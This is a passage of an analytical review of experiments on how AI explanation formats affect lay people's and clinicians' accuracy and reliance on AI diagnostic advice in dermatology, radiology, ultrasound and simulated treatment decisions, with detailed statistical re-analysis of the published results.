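At the break-even AI accuracy of 58 percent, people would do slightly worse with either format than with no AI. Written explanations start to beat unaided judgement when the AI is 61 percent accurate, and the bare prediction does so at 63 percent. On these figures, people would do better on average with written explanations than with the bare prediction whenever the AI was worth consulting.

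The calculation assumes that the four effects stay the same at any level of AI accuracy, which is unlikely. A less accurate AI would also make mistakes on easier photographs, where people could reject its advice more readily, and people who noticed several mistakes might start to ignore it. The estimates of the four effects are also imprecise. In the statistical model, the extra loss from written explanations when the AI was wrong could be as large as 14 points, or there could instead be a gain of 1 point, so the break-even point could be far from 58 percent.

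The average also counts every error as equally bad. At the AI accuracy in the experiment, written explanations add 48 right answers for every 13 errors they add, compared with showing the prediction alone. They are better only if an added error does less than about 3.7 times as much harm as an added right answer does good. Someone who accepts a wrong "harmless mole" verdict may leave a cancer untreated, which could easily be worse than several unnecessary visits to a doctor. The published effects do not separate missed cancers from false alarms for each format, so they do not show which format is safer.

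In Zewe's article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the model hurts performance more when it is wrong than it helps when it is right. This is true for a single photograph, but over the whole set the total gains were larger than the losses because correct predictions were much more common.

### A better average with more overreliance

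Compared with the bare prediction, written explanations gave the average lay participant about half a right answer more over the ten photographs on which the AI was right, and about an eighth of a right answer fewer over the two on which it was wrong. The rate of overreliance rose by more than the rate of underreliance fell, but overreliance was possible on far fewer photographs. Raees and Papangelis warn about this situation, in which people who merely comply with an accurate system perform better without relying on it appropriately.

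The task has only two possible answers, so any accuracy lost when the AI was wrong is an equal increase in agreement with it. Compared with the prediction alone, written explanations raised agreement with correct predictions by 4.8 points and with wrong ones by 6.5. By this measure, discrimination between correct and wrong predictions became slightly worse, though the 1.7-point difference could easily be due to chance.

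RAIR and RSR might give a different impression. The preprint does not report them, but they can be calculated from the table if we assume that unaided accuracy was about 70 percent on both kinds of photograph and that nobody changed an answer that the AI agreed with.

| Format | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| Written explanation | 0.44 | 0.70 |

On these assumptions, people with written explanations switched to right advice in 44 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent without them, and to wrong advice in 30 percent, compared with 21 percent. Written explanations seem to have made people follow the AI more, but whether they changed people's ability to tell right advice from wrong depends on the measure.

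The results for confidence are clearer. When the AI was wrong, written explanations weakened the link between lay people's confidence and their accuracy (p < 0.001), so their confidence was a worse guide to which answers needed a second opinion.

### Physicians

Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5 percent of cases, and one of their three diagnoses was right in 16.1 percent. These figures are low because it is hard to name a disease from one photograph, without a history or an examination. With the AI, the first figure rose by about 21 percentage points and the second by about 43.

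| Format | Gain in first diagnosis | Gain in any of three diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Written explanation | +17.7 | +36.9 |

On their first diagnosis, physicians gained most from the bare prediction and least from written explanations, the reverse of the order for lay people. The 8-point gap between the two was not significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 21 points in favour of the bare prediction to 4 points in favour of written explanations. Physicians gained most from the heat map when all three of their diagnoses counted. The data therefore do not establish which format is best for physicians, and they give no sign that written explanations helped them more than a bare prediction. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026),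 a trade report on the published article, gives the same two gains for the first diagnosis and also notes that the difference is not significant.

Written explanations may have helped physicians judge how confident to be. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without the AI (p = 0.018 for the difference). Judging by its own p-value, the 0.49 correlation seems to come from only about 26 physicians.

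### How much harm wrong advice could do

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed in any format, with estimated effects between 0 and 2 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the errors. But the task gave little chance of showing the opposite, because most physicians did not have the right answer before they saw the AI's advice.

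Lay people with written explanations gave up about 30 percent of their right answers when the AI was wrong (21.1 ÷ 69.7). If physicians had done so at the same rate, their accuracy would have fallen by only about 3.5 points (0.30 × 11.5).

The 153 physicians saw about 380 wrong predictions in total. At 11.5 percent accuracy, their first diagnosis would have been right in only about 44 of these cases. The reported result must come from even fewer, because only physicians in the human-first order gave an unaided answer, and they were divided among four formats. A loss of 3.5 points in one format would amount to one or two cases.

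Accuracy also does not capture cases where a physician switches from one wrong diagnosis to another on the AI's advice. Suppose a photograph shows Lyme disease, the physician first writes "psoriasis", and the AI suggests atopic dermatitis. If the physician switches to atopic dermatitis, they have accepted wrong advice, but their accuracy is zero before and after. This can happen when there are dozens of possible diseases, but not when there are only two options. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would have tested their resistance to wrong advice directly.

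Physicians also often didn't follow correct advice. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was correct in about 33 percent of cases, although the AI was correct in 79 percent. If wrong advice had no effect, the overall gain implies that physicians put the AI's correct diagnosis first in only about 30 percent of the cases where their own was wrong. This is close to the figure for lay people who saw only a prediction. Some of the physicians' resistance to the AI's errors may therefore be a general reluctance to change their diagnosis. One of their three diagnoses was correct in about 60 percent of cases, so they often seem to have listed the AI's diagnosis second or third.

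Other experiments have found that specialists and doctors do follow wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave numerical assessments before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI (a weight of advice of 0.51), whether this made their assessment better or worse. The numerical scale could show partial movement towards a wrong answer, which the skin task could not. Doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study of trust-timed explanations also accepted some wrong diagnoses, even when they saw no explanation.

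### Medical students

The students are a better comparison for the physicians than the lay participants are, because students and physicians did the same task with the same AI. Xu and colleagues report that students relied on the AI more than physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

The study calls participants deferential if their final answers were right only when the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037). It was 7.3 points lower among those who knew more about skin disease (p = 0.005).

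A person can fall into this category without deferring to the AI at all. Someone who ignored the AI and was right in 11.5 percent of cases would miss every case in a set of 2.5 wrong predictions with a probability of

(1 − 0.115)^2.5 = 0.74

About three quarters of such people would count as deferential. A lay person who ignored the AI and was right 69.7 percent of the time would have a 9 percent chance of missing both photographs. In the harder task, most people classed as deferential are those who couldn't diagnose the difficult cases. Students may have been classed this way more often because they knew less dermatology, not because they gave in to the AI more.

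The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people had been less accurate before they saw the AI (65.8 percent against 72.5), with a larger difference among physicians. Xu and colleagues infer that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. This may be true, but less accurate people would be over-represented in the deferential group even if nobody had listened to the AI.

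*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, says that resistance to wrong advice rose directly with clinical experience. But in the preprint's figures, people with 10 to 20 years of experience deferred significantly less often than those with 1 to 3 years, while people with 5 to 10 years or more than 20 years did not.

In the same article, lead author Xuhai Xu explains the pattern by saying that an expert can test an explanation against what they already know, while for a less experienced user it may become part of the evidence. The asymmetric mole illustrates how this could happen. But the experiment did not measure how participants used the reasons, and the preprint reports no test of whether written explanations in particular misled students more than physicians.

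### Seeing the AI's advice first

Once everyone had seen the advice and decided twice, it made no detectable difference to accuracy whether they had first decided alone or seen the AI first. Lay people who decided first were 0.5 points more accurate than those who saw the AI first (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 2.6). Physicians who decided first were 2 points less accurate (−9.1 to 5.0).

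The two orders could again have equal averages but differ in overreliance. The share of deferential participants is more useful here than in the comparison with students, because random assignment should have made participants in the two orders similar in skill. A difference between the groups is therefore likely to come from the order.

| Format | Lay people | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +9.7 | −0.2 |
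| Heat map | +9.9 | +9.9 |
| Similar images | +9.8 | +9.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.4 | +12.1 |

The table shows how many percentage points higher the share was when the AI came first, after adjustment for other differences between people. None of the eight differences is significant by itself, but each format had its own participants, so the results can be combined. For lay people, the average difference is about 9 points, with an approximate 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 15. This is fairly good evidence that seeing the AI first increases overreliance. For physicians, the average is about 8 points, with an interval from −1 to 17. Their large difference for written explanations, 19 points before adjustment, comes from a small number of physicians.

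The published article makes a weaker claim than the preprint about the effect of seeing the AI first. The preprint's abstract said that this order led to worse outcomes in both groups when the AI was wrong. The published abstract, which Stanford University lists among a co-author's publications, says only that it "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". Columbia DBMI's article keeps the stronger claim and describes clinicians as noticeably more deferential when they saw the AI first.

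A trial with more realistic cases gives some reason to show the AI's diagnosis before physicians make their own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases based on real patients. A customised version of GPT-4 offered its diagnoses before or after the physician's. The trial tested the effect of this order, not of explanation formats or repetition.

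Physicians scored 85 percent when the AI answered first and 82 percent when it answered second, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.22). The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026). Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's advice, and the AI alone scored at least as high as either group, so following it closely was usually a good policy. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what happens when the AI is wrong.

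The order may also have changed the AI's advice. Physicians in the AI-second group pasted their own answers into the chat with the case. The researchers had told GPT-4 to analyse the case independently first, but based on the transcripts, the physicians' answers appear to have influenced it. Deciding first may keep a person from being anchored by a chatbot, but showing the chatbot their answer makes its second opinion less independent.

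### Differences between the groups

The contrast between lay people and physicians does not isolate expertise, because the two groups differed in several other ways.

| | Lay people | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Task | choose between two answers | name up to three diseases |
| Unaided accuracy | 69.7% | 11.5% |
| AI accuracy | 83.3% | about 79% |
| Intended reader of the written explanations | a lay person | a medical expert |
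| Recruitment | Prolific and Facebook | clinical networks and platforms |

Any of these differences could affect how people responded to the formats. A written reason may be more persuasive when people are choosing between only two options. A disease name alone may help a physician more than a lay person because it reminds the physician of a condition they had not considered. Because physicians' starting accuracy was low, wrong advice could not reduce it much, while correct advice could raise it a lot. This alone would make physicians look as if they benefited from the AI without being harmed by it.

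Xu and colleagues say the two studies are not directly comparable, so they added the students. Comparing students with physicians removes the differences in task and AI, but the two groups still differ in age, training and starting accuracy, and the measure of deference depends on skill.

A stronger test would also give physicians the mole task that the lay people did. Both groups could then read the same explanations. Physicians would probably start with higher accuracy, so wrong advice could measurably lower it. If they still kept more of their right answers than lay people did, expertise would be a much more convincing explanation.

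The comparison also cannot show how explanations work in a clinic, because the physicians, like the lay people, took part in an online experiment and had no patient to question or examine. Calling the physicians' results "clinical" and the lay people's "laboratory" would confuse who the users are with where they work. A physician in practice has more information to help catch an error, but also less time and more at stake. The ranking of formats may not hold for other medical images either, since a radiology trial described in the next section found a different one.

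Each person saw only 12 photographs, and Xu and colleagues did not compare responses to early and late photographs. Participants also could not ask follow-up questions about the explanations. For example, a lay person who read that the two halves of a mole did not match could not ask whether harmless moles are sometimes asymmetric. The answer might have weakened the case for melanoma, or GPT-4V might have defended the diagnosis it had been told to explain.

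## Explanation formats tested on specialists who read medical scans

The primary care physicians in the skin study could rarely name the disease without help, so they knew too little to check a written explanation well. Radiologists, who specialise in reading medical scans, should be better able to check one. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each.

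The cases came from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis in their own words. Of the 101 radiologists, 24 worked without AI. The others saw advice from a February 2024 version of GPT-4: 24 saw a short answer, 30 saw a list of its five most likely diagnoses with a brief reason for each, and 23 saw step-by-step reasoning for a single diagnosis. The experiment tested explanation formats but not repetition. Nobody gave a first answer before seeing the advice, so RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated.

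### One patient, three kinds of advice

One case described a 59-year-old woman whose right eye, blind for several years, had been painful and inflamed for four days. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and many more in the liver. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye's middle layer.

GPT-4's short answer was metastatic cancer, possibly from a melanoma in the choroid, which is part of that layer. The step-by-step version diagnosed metastatic melanoma of the eye and gave six supporting points. The list of possible diagnoses started with metastatic carcinoma, followed by four other conditions, and left out melanoma.

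The short answer gave a diagnosis and summarised the main findings. Short answers averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for step-by-step reasoning and 209 for the lists. The experiment therefore compared longer explanations with very brief ones, rather than with no explanation.

In this example, the step-by-step version gave the diagnosis before the reasons. A language model writes from beginning to end, so those reasons cannot have led it to the diagnosis. One of the reasons was also weak. Under the heading "Pathological Confirmation", GPT-4 noted that surgeons had removed the eye, but the case description didn't say what the tissue showed.

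### Accuracy by format

| Format | GPT-4 alone | Radiologists' gain over no AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| List of five | 65% (first item), 80% (any item) | +2.5 points | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Step-by-step | 80% | +12.2 points | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Only the radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning did significantly better than those with no AI (p = 0.001). They outperformed those shown the list by 9.7 points (p = 0.004) and those shown the short answer by 7.2 points (p = 0.040, interval 0.3 to 14.2). The last result is borderline and would not remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. No group of radiologists did better than GPT-4 alone.

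Of the 156 radiologists who agreed to take part, 42 did not finish and 11 failed the attention check. With about 25 people per group, uneven dropout could have shifted the averages by a few points. The radiologists rated the three formats as about equally helpful, despite the differences in accuracy.

### Right advice followed and wrong advice overridden

Spitzer and colleagues classed each of GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations as correct or incorrect. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's or, for the list format, the first item on the list.

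| Format | Right diagnosis, sound explanation | Right diagnosis, faulty explanation | Wrong diagnosis, sound explanation | Wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

The list did the most harm when GPT-4 was wrong. Radiologists who saw it overrode a wrong first item only 20 to 37 percent of the time, while the other two groups overrode wrong diagnoses about 70 percent of the time. The first item was wrong in seven cases, and in three of them the right diagnosis was second on the list.

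The paper concludes that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct GPT-4's errors. It helped more than the list did, but no more than the short answer. Radiologists overrode 69.6 percent of wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and between 69.4 and 75.0 percent with the short answer.

The quality of the reasons also made little visible difference. Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was faulty (94.0 percent) than when it was sound (90.8 percent). The comparison is rough because the cases were different, but there is no sign in it that radiologists were checking the steps. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where several of the researchers work, stated that short answers and lists without elaboration can lead to misplaced confidence. The figures support this for lists but not for short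 answers.

### How much came from better advice

GPT-4 was right in 16 of 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 15 with the short answer. Better advice could therefore explain part of the 7.2-point advantage, and the published percentages allow a rough estimate of how much. Only one division of the cases fits them, and it implies that radiologists followed 92.4 percent of right diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and 88.9 percent with the short answer. The share of all cases in which they followed a right diagnosis was then

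step-by-step: 0.80 × 92.4 = 73.9 percent

short answer: 0.75 × 88.9 = 66.7 percent

The 7.2-point gap equals the difference in accuracy, so the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from cases where GPT-4 was right, not from catching its mistakes.

If radiologists had followed correct step-by-step diagnoses only 88.9 percent of the time, the first figure would have been 71.1 percent. GPT-4's one extra correct answer therefore explains at most 4.4 points of the advantage. It probably explains between 3 and 4.4 points, because some radiologists would have diagnosed that patient correctly even if GPT-4's advice had been wrong. The remaining 3 or 4 points could easily be due to chance.

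The one extra correct answer may have been luck. The researchers ran GPT-4 at a setting that makes its output vary, so another run could have removed or reversed the difference.

### The adjusted analyses

Spitzer and colleagues also tried to separate the format from other influences.

| Analysis | Advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the short answer |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 7.2 points (p = 0.040) |
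| Adjusted for radiologists' experience and skills | 7.0 points (p = 0.081) as printed |
| Adjusted for time taken and length of texts | 2.5 points (no test reported) |
| Adjusted for correctness of GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation | odds of a right answer 1.7 times as high (p = 0.016) |
| Only cases where correctness was the same in all formats | 4.4 points (not significant) |

The second row is unreliable because the paper gives the same figures for the short answer's advantage over no AI. If the figures belong to that comparison, step-by-step reasoning would have an 8.1-point advantage over the short answer, with an unknown p-value. The third row is hard to interpret because the formats differ partly in length.

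The fourth row is the best evidence that the format itself helped, but it adjusts for the quality of the explanations as well as the diagnoses. By the same reconstruction as above, 12 of the 20 step-by-step explanations were faulty, compared with 5 of the short ones. If faulty explanations go with lower accuracy, the adjustment raises the estimated benefit of step-by-step reasoning by correcting for faults that radiologists would still encounter in practice.

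The last row avoids that problem by comparing the formats on the same cases, but judging by the percentages, only eight cases remained. Accuracy on these was 77.6 percent without AI, 89.6 percent with the short answer, 94.0 percent with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8 percent with the list. The list did no worse than the other formats here, so its poor overall result seems to come from cases where its first item was wrong. The researchers point out that this analysis leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference.

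The gain over no AI and the advantage over the list are therefore well supported. It is still unclear whether radiologists do better with step-by-step reasoning than with a short answer giving the same diagnosis.

### Gestational age in three stages

A different design keeps the AI's answer fixed and adds the explanation later, as Cohen and colleagues did with visual puzzles. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) used this design in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar in the United Kingdom estimated gestational age (how far a pregnancy had progressed) from 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads.

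The clinicians first worked alone. At least a day later, they saw the images with the AI's estimate, which was a range of about two weeks. At least a day after that, they saw both the estimate and an explanation. The AI was an adapted version of ProtoPNet, a neural network that compares parts of a new image with parts of its training images. The explanation showed the matching parts, with heat maps.

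| Stage | Average error | Estimates within the AI's range |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 23.5 days | 35% |
| With the AI's estimate | 15.7 days | 70% |
| With the estimate and explanation | 14.3 days | 73% |

The estimate significantly reduced the error (p = 0.008), but the explanation made no significant further difference (p = 0.6). That test treated the stages as if different people had taken part in each. When each clinician is compared with themselves, the explanation reduced the error by an average of 1.4 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 4.5-day reduction to a 1.7-day increase.

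The AI's average error was 9.4 days, so clinicians would have done better on average by adopting its estimates. Their hesitation was somewhat understandable, because sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, and none had trained to judge age by eye.

Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate if the clinician moved towards the AI's estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, or did not move towards it when it was no closer. By this measure, appropriate reliance was 65.8 percent without explanations and 69.2 percent with them (p = 0.3). With explanations, underreliance was about twice as common as overreliance. Some of that underreliance may be an artefact of this definition, since a clinician who already agreed with the AI and kept the same estimate could count as underrelying.

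### Differences between clinicians

With explanations, six clinicians became more accurate, by 0.2 to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by 0.4 to 4.6 days. The paper describes agreement with the AI for five individual clinicians, and the next table covers them.

| Clinician | Agreement without explanation | Agreement with explanation | Change in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 98% | −7.1 days |
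| B | 29% | 37% | −7.1 days |
| C | 100% | 100% | −1.1 days |
| D | 100% | 100% | +0.4 days |
| E | 97% | 69% | +4.4 days |

Clinician A wrote that seeing where the AI was looking had improved their trust and understanding. Clinician E lost interest in the AI after seeing its explanations and stopped revealing its predictions. The explanations raised Clinician A's reliance and lowered Clinician E's, and both changes affected accuracy because the AI was usually closer to the truth.

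Some of the variation is noise. If a clinician's error on a single image typically changed by 15 days between stages, their average change over 65 images would have a standard error of about 2 days. The changes for C and D are well within that range, while those for A, B and E are larger than chance would usually produce.

Even the larger changes may not have come from the explanations. By the third stage, participants were viewing the same images for the third time, and, as in the puzzle study, no comparison group did so without explanations. Practice, boredom or a change of mind about the AI could each have altered the estimates. The researchers raise this possibility when discussing confidence, which rose slightly at each stage.

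Clinicians who found the explanations more helpful also improved more (r = −0.74 with the change in error, p = 0.014). Nicolson and colleagues suggest that participants knew when explanations were helping them. But participants who came to agree with the AI may have rated its explanations more highly because they agreed with it, and become more accurate because the AI was accurate. With ten participants, the correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.9.

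Nothing measured beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit, but the study could detect only very strong predictors with a sample of ten. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* describes a study in which AI also improved some radiologists' performance and worsened others'. The AI in that study gave predictions without explanations, so clinicians seem to differ in how they use the advice itself as well as the explanations.

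### Ignored advice on brain scans

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 125 participants from ten countries. The trial randomised the order of its stages, which prevents practice from favouring one of them. *The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the trial, and *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results.

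Fifty radiologists and 75 novices (other physicians and medical trainees) looked for bleeding inside the skull in 50 head CT scans. They read the scans in three separate sessions: without AI, with an AI verdict, and with a verdict and annotations on the scan. The AI's advice was right in 80 percent of cases. The trial compared formats over repeated sessions but did not test whether responses to explanations changed with repetition.

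Ignoring right advice reduced diagnostic performance more than following wrong advice did. This result depends partly on how often the AI was right. The question had only two answers, so every error was either a rejection of right advice or an acceptance of wrong advice. Over 50 scans,

errors = 40 × (share of right advice rejected) + 10 × (share of wrong advice accepted)

If an AI were right on 40 of 50 scans, a reader who rejected 15 percent of its right advice and accepted 50 percent of its wrong advice would make 6 errors of underreliance and 5 of overreliance. Underreliance can therefore cause more errors than overreliance even when readers are much worse at resisting wrong advice than at accepting right advice. If the AI were right on only 30 scans, the same reader would make 4.5 errors of underreliance and 10 of overreliance.

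*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that had the opposite balance, with more errors when the AI suggestion was wrong than when it was right. The simulated suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong, which is about 5 errors on the 28 mammograms with right suggestions and 6.5 on the 12 with wrong ones. Inexperienced readers made about 6 and 10 errors, respectively.

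*Calibrating Reliance* (2026) reports results consistent with the brain-scan trial. In simulations that used the two-stage design with more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, ignoring the advice was the more common and more consequential problem.

According to Gaube and colleagues, annotations reduced underreliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. In the main result from Yesil's summary, correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI, which would raise an accuracy of 80 percent to 88 percent. This comparison does not isolate the benefit of annotations, and much of the gain may come from the correct advice itself. Annotations did not make reading significantly faster.

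### Possible reasons for the conflicting rankings

Step-by-step reasoning ranked first with the radiologists, while written explanations helped the primary care physicians least with their first diagnosis. Chance may explain part of this conflict, since the effect of written explanations was barely significant for the radiologists and not significant for the physicians. But a gap this large between the two results would arise by chance only about 4 percent of the time, or about 11 percent if 3 or 4 points of the radiologists' gain came from better diagnoses.

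The AI's diagnosis was the same in every explanation format in the skin study, but GPT-4's diagnoses for the radiologists depended on the prompt, so only the radiologists could benefit from a format that produced better diagnoses.

Spitzer and colleagues conjecture that radiologists could check each step against what they knew. Their data give this little support, because radiologists overrode no more errors with step-by-step reasoning than with the short answer. The reasoning may instead have made correct diagnoses more convincing, or reminded radiologists of findings that supported them. Nobody has tested any of these possibilities.

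Expertise might still matter, since a 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reports that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. This could explain why longer reasons did not mislead the radiologists, but not why those reasons would help them. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) had found in an earlier experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, that correct, annotated advice helped physicians who were not radiologists, so greater expertise does not always go with a greater benefit from explanations.

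The researchers suggest that the list did poorly because five named options create an illusion of completeness, so physicians stop considering others. The case of the woman with uveal melanoma shows how this could happen, because her list omitted the right diagnosis. But this cannot explain why radiologists often chose a wrong first item when the right diagnosis was second. They may have assumed the list was ordered by probability, though this is also conjecture.

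Experiments with other scans show that people trained in radiology can still rely too much on AI advice that comes with an explanation. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) studied 85 healthcare practitioners reading chest X-rays. Written explanations caused significant overreliance, and adding heat maps to the text reduced it. But AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that heat maps did not protect radiologists from wrong advice on mammograms in an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues. The researchers suggested several possible reasons, including misread heat maps and time pressure.

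An experiment that gave radiologists and primary care physicians the same scans and AI diagnoses, with and without reasons, would show whether expertise changes how useful the reasons are. If some correct diagnoses came with faulty reasons, it would also show whether the doctors check the reasons or are merely reassured by them.

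## Physicians advised by AI over a run of patients and in conversation

Physicians who see many patients can check an AI's advice against their patients' outcomes as well as the AI's reasons. In two online experiments, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026, *Doctors vs. Algorithms*) tested whether physicians do this. The 223 participants said they worked as doctors, with an average of 13 years of experience in the first experiment and 11 in the second.

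Participants imagined treating a rare disease with a drug still under development. They saw 60 fictional patients one after another, and an AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as "lowly sensitive". For each patient, they decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

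The labels were uninformative in both experiments. In the first, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70 percent recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. No real AI produced the labels, and they came without explanations, so the experiments did not test the effect of explanations. They did not test the effect of repetition either, because everyone saw the same number of patients.

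| | Experiment 1 (drug works) | Experiment 2 (drug does nothing) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the drug to "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Gave the drug to "lowly sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "lowly sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The labels significantly affected both treatment and ratings in each experiment (p < 0.001). Vinas and colleagues report each physician's choices as a total over all 60 patients, so the results do not show whether the labels lost influence as physicians saw more patients. Some physicians may have started to treat the two types more alike. But the ratings given after the last patient still differed by about 20 points, so any correction was incomplete.

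### How treatment choices hid the error

The physicians' own decisions made the labels look accurate. In the first experiment, they treated an average of 26.8 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 16.7 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" ones. The expected numbers of recoveries are

highly sensitive: 26.8 × 0.70 + 3.2 × 0.20 = 19.4

lowly sensitive: 16.7 × 0.70 + 13.3 × 0.20 = 14.4

Patients with the favourable label recovered more often, but only because more of them got the drug. A physician could discover this only by comparing the two types' recovery rates among treated patients, which were about 70 percent for both. If physicians had treated all 30 "lowly sensitive" patients, about 21 would have recovered instead of 14.

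In the second experiment, about 21 of 30 patients recovered in each group, so total recoveries did not support the labels. However, physicians saw about 16 "highly sensitive" patients recover after taking the drug, compared with about 8 "lowly sensitive" ones. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people judge a treatment partly by how often they see treatment and recovery together, and neglect the patients who recover without it. Consistent with this, physicians who treated more "lowly sensitive" patients also rated the drug as more effective for them (r = 0.57). The correlation could also arise because physicians who believed in the drug gave it more often.

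The rating of about 68 for a useless drug may partly reflect how participants understood the question. Vinas and colleagues define effectiveness as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it. A physician who took effectiveness to mean the share of treated patients who recovered would have answered 70 in both experiments, which is close to the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients. This reading cannot explain why patients with the other label received ratings about 20 points lower.

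Each physician also had less evidence than the averages suggest. With 27 treated patients of one type and 17 of the other, the difference between the two groups' recovery rates has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. A physician who initially believed the label could reasonably have still partly believed it after 60 patients. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been sensible for an unfamiliar disease, but argue that the recovery rates should at least have changed the physicians' ratings of the drug.

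Medical training did not prevent the error, since an earlier study by the same team had found the same pattern among anonymous internet users, using labels that were not attributed to an AI. No group of physicians saw labels from a human source, so the experiments do not show that physicians defer to an AI's labels more than to any others. In the first experiment, participants rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, and their ratings had no detectable relationship with how much the labels affected treatment.

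Feedback worked better in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, where people who learned the right answer after each conversation became less willing to follow an inaccurate model. The doctors who received trust-timed explanations also learned the right diagnosis after each case. The physicians treating fictional patients learned only the outcome of their own choice, not of the alternatives. Medical practice usually offers this weaker kind of feedback, so physicians may not notice a wrong label even after treating many patients.

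### Automation bias in written cases

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice uncritically. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among clinicians using decision-support systems. The review suggests that fluent language models could make it worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

The review's clearest evidence is the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which even very experienced radiologists did much worse when the AI was wrong. All 27 radiologists first read ten scans on which the supposed AI was always right, which was meant to make it credible, and then 40 on which some of its suggestions were wrong. Because no group skipped the first ten, the experiment cannot show whether the good start made the radiologists easier to mislead.

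*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

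| | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The reasoning score covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. According to MedPath's record of the trial, the score for the first-choice diagnosis was full marks for the best answer and half marks for a reasonable alternative.

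These averages understate the effect on the cases with errors, because half of the cases had none. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the unadjusted loss of 11.6 points in the reasoning score corresponds to about 23 points on those cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted the recommendations. If the others were unaffected, the loss on those cases would be about 33 points among participants who consulted them.

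Some of this loss may not be automation bias. The comparison group had correct advice, which probably helped with cases they could not have solved alone. A physician who rejected every planted error but did not know the right diagnosis would still have scored lower than that group. Because no group worked without AI, the trial cannot separate the harm of wrong advice from the loss of correct advice. It also didn't record a first answer before the advice, so RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated. The trial tested the effect of the advice's accuracy, not of explanations or repetition.

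### A warning light for each case

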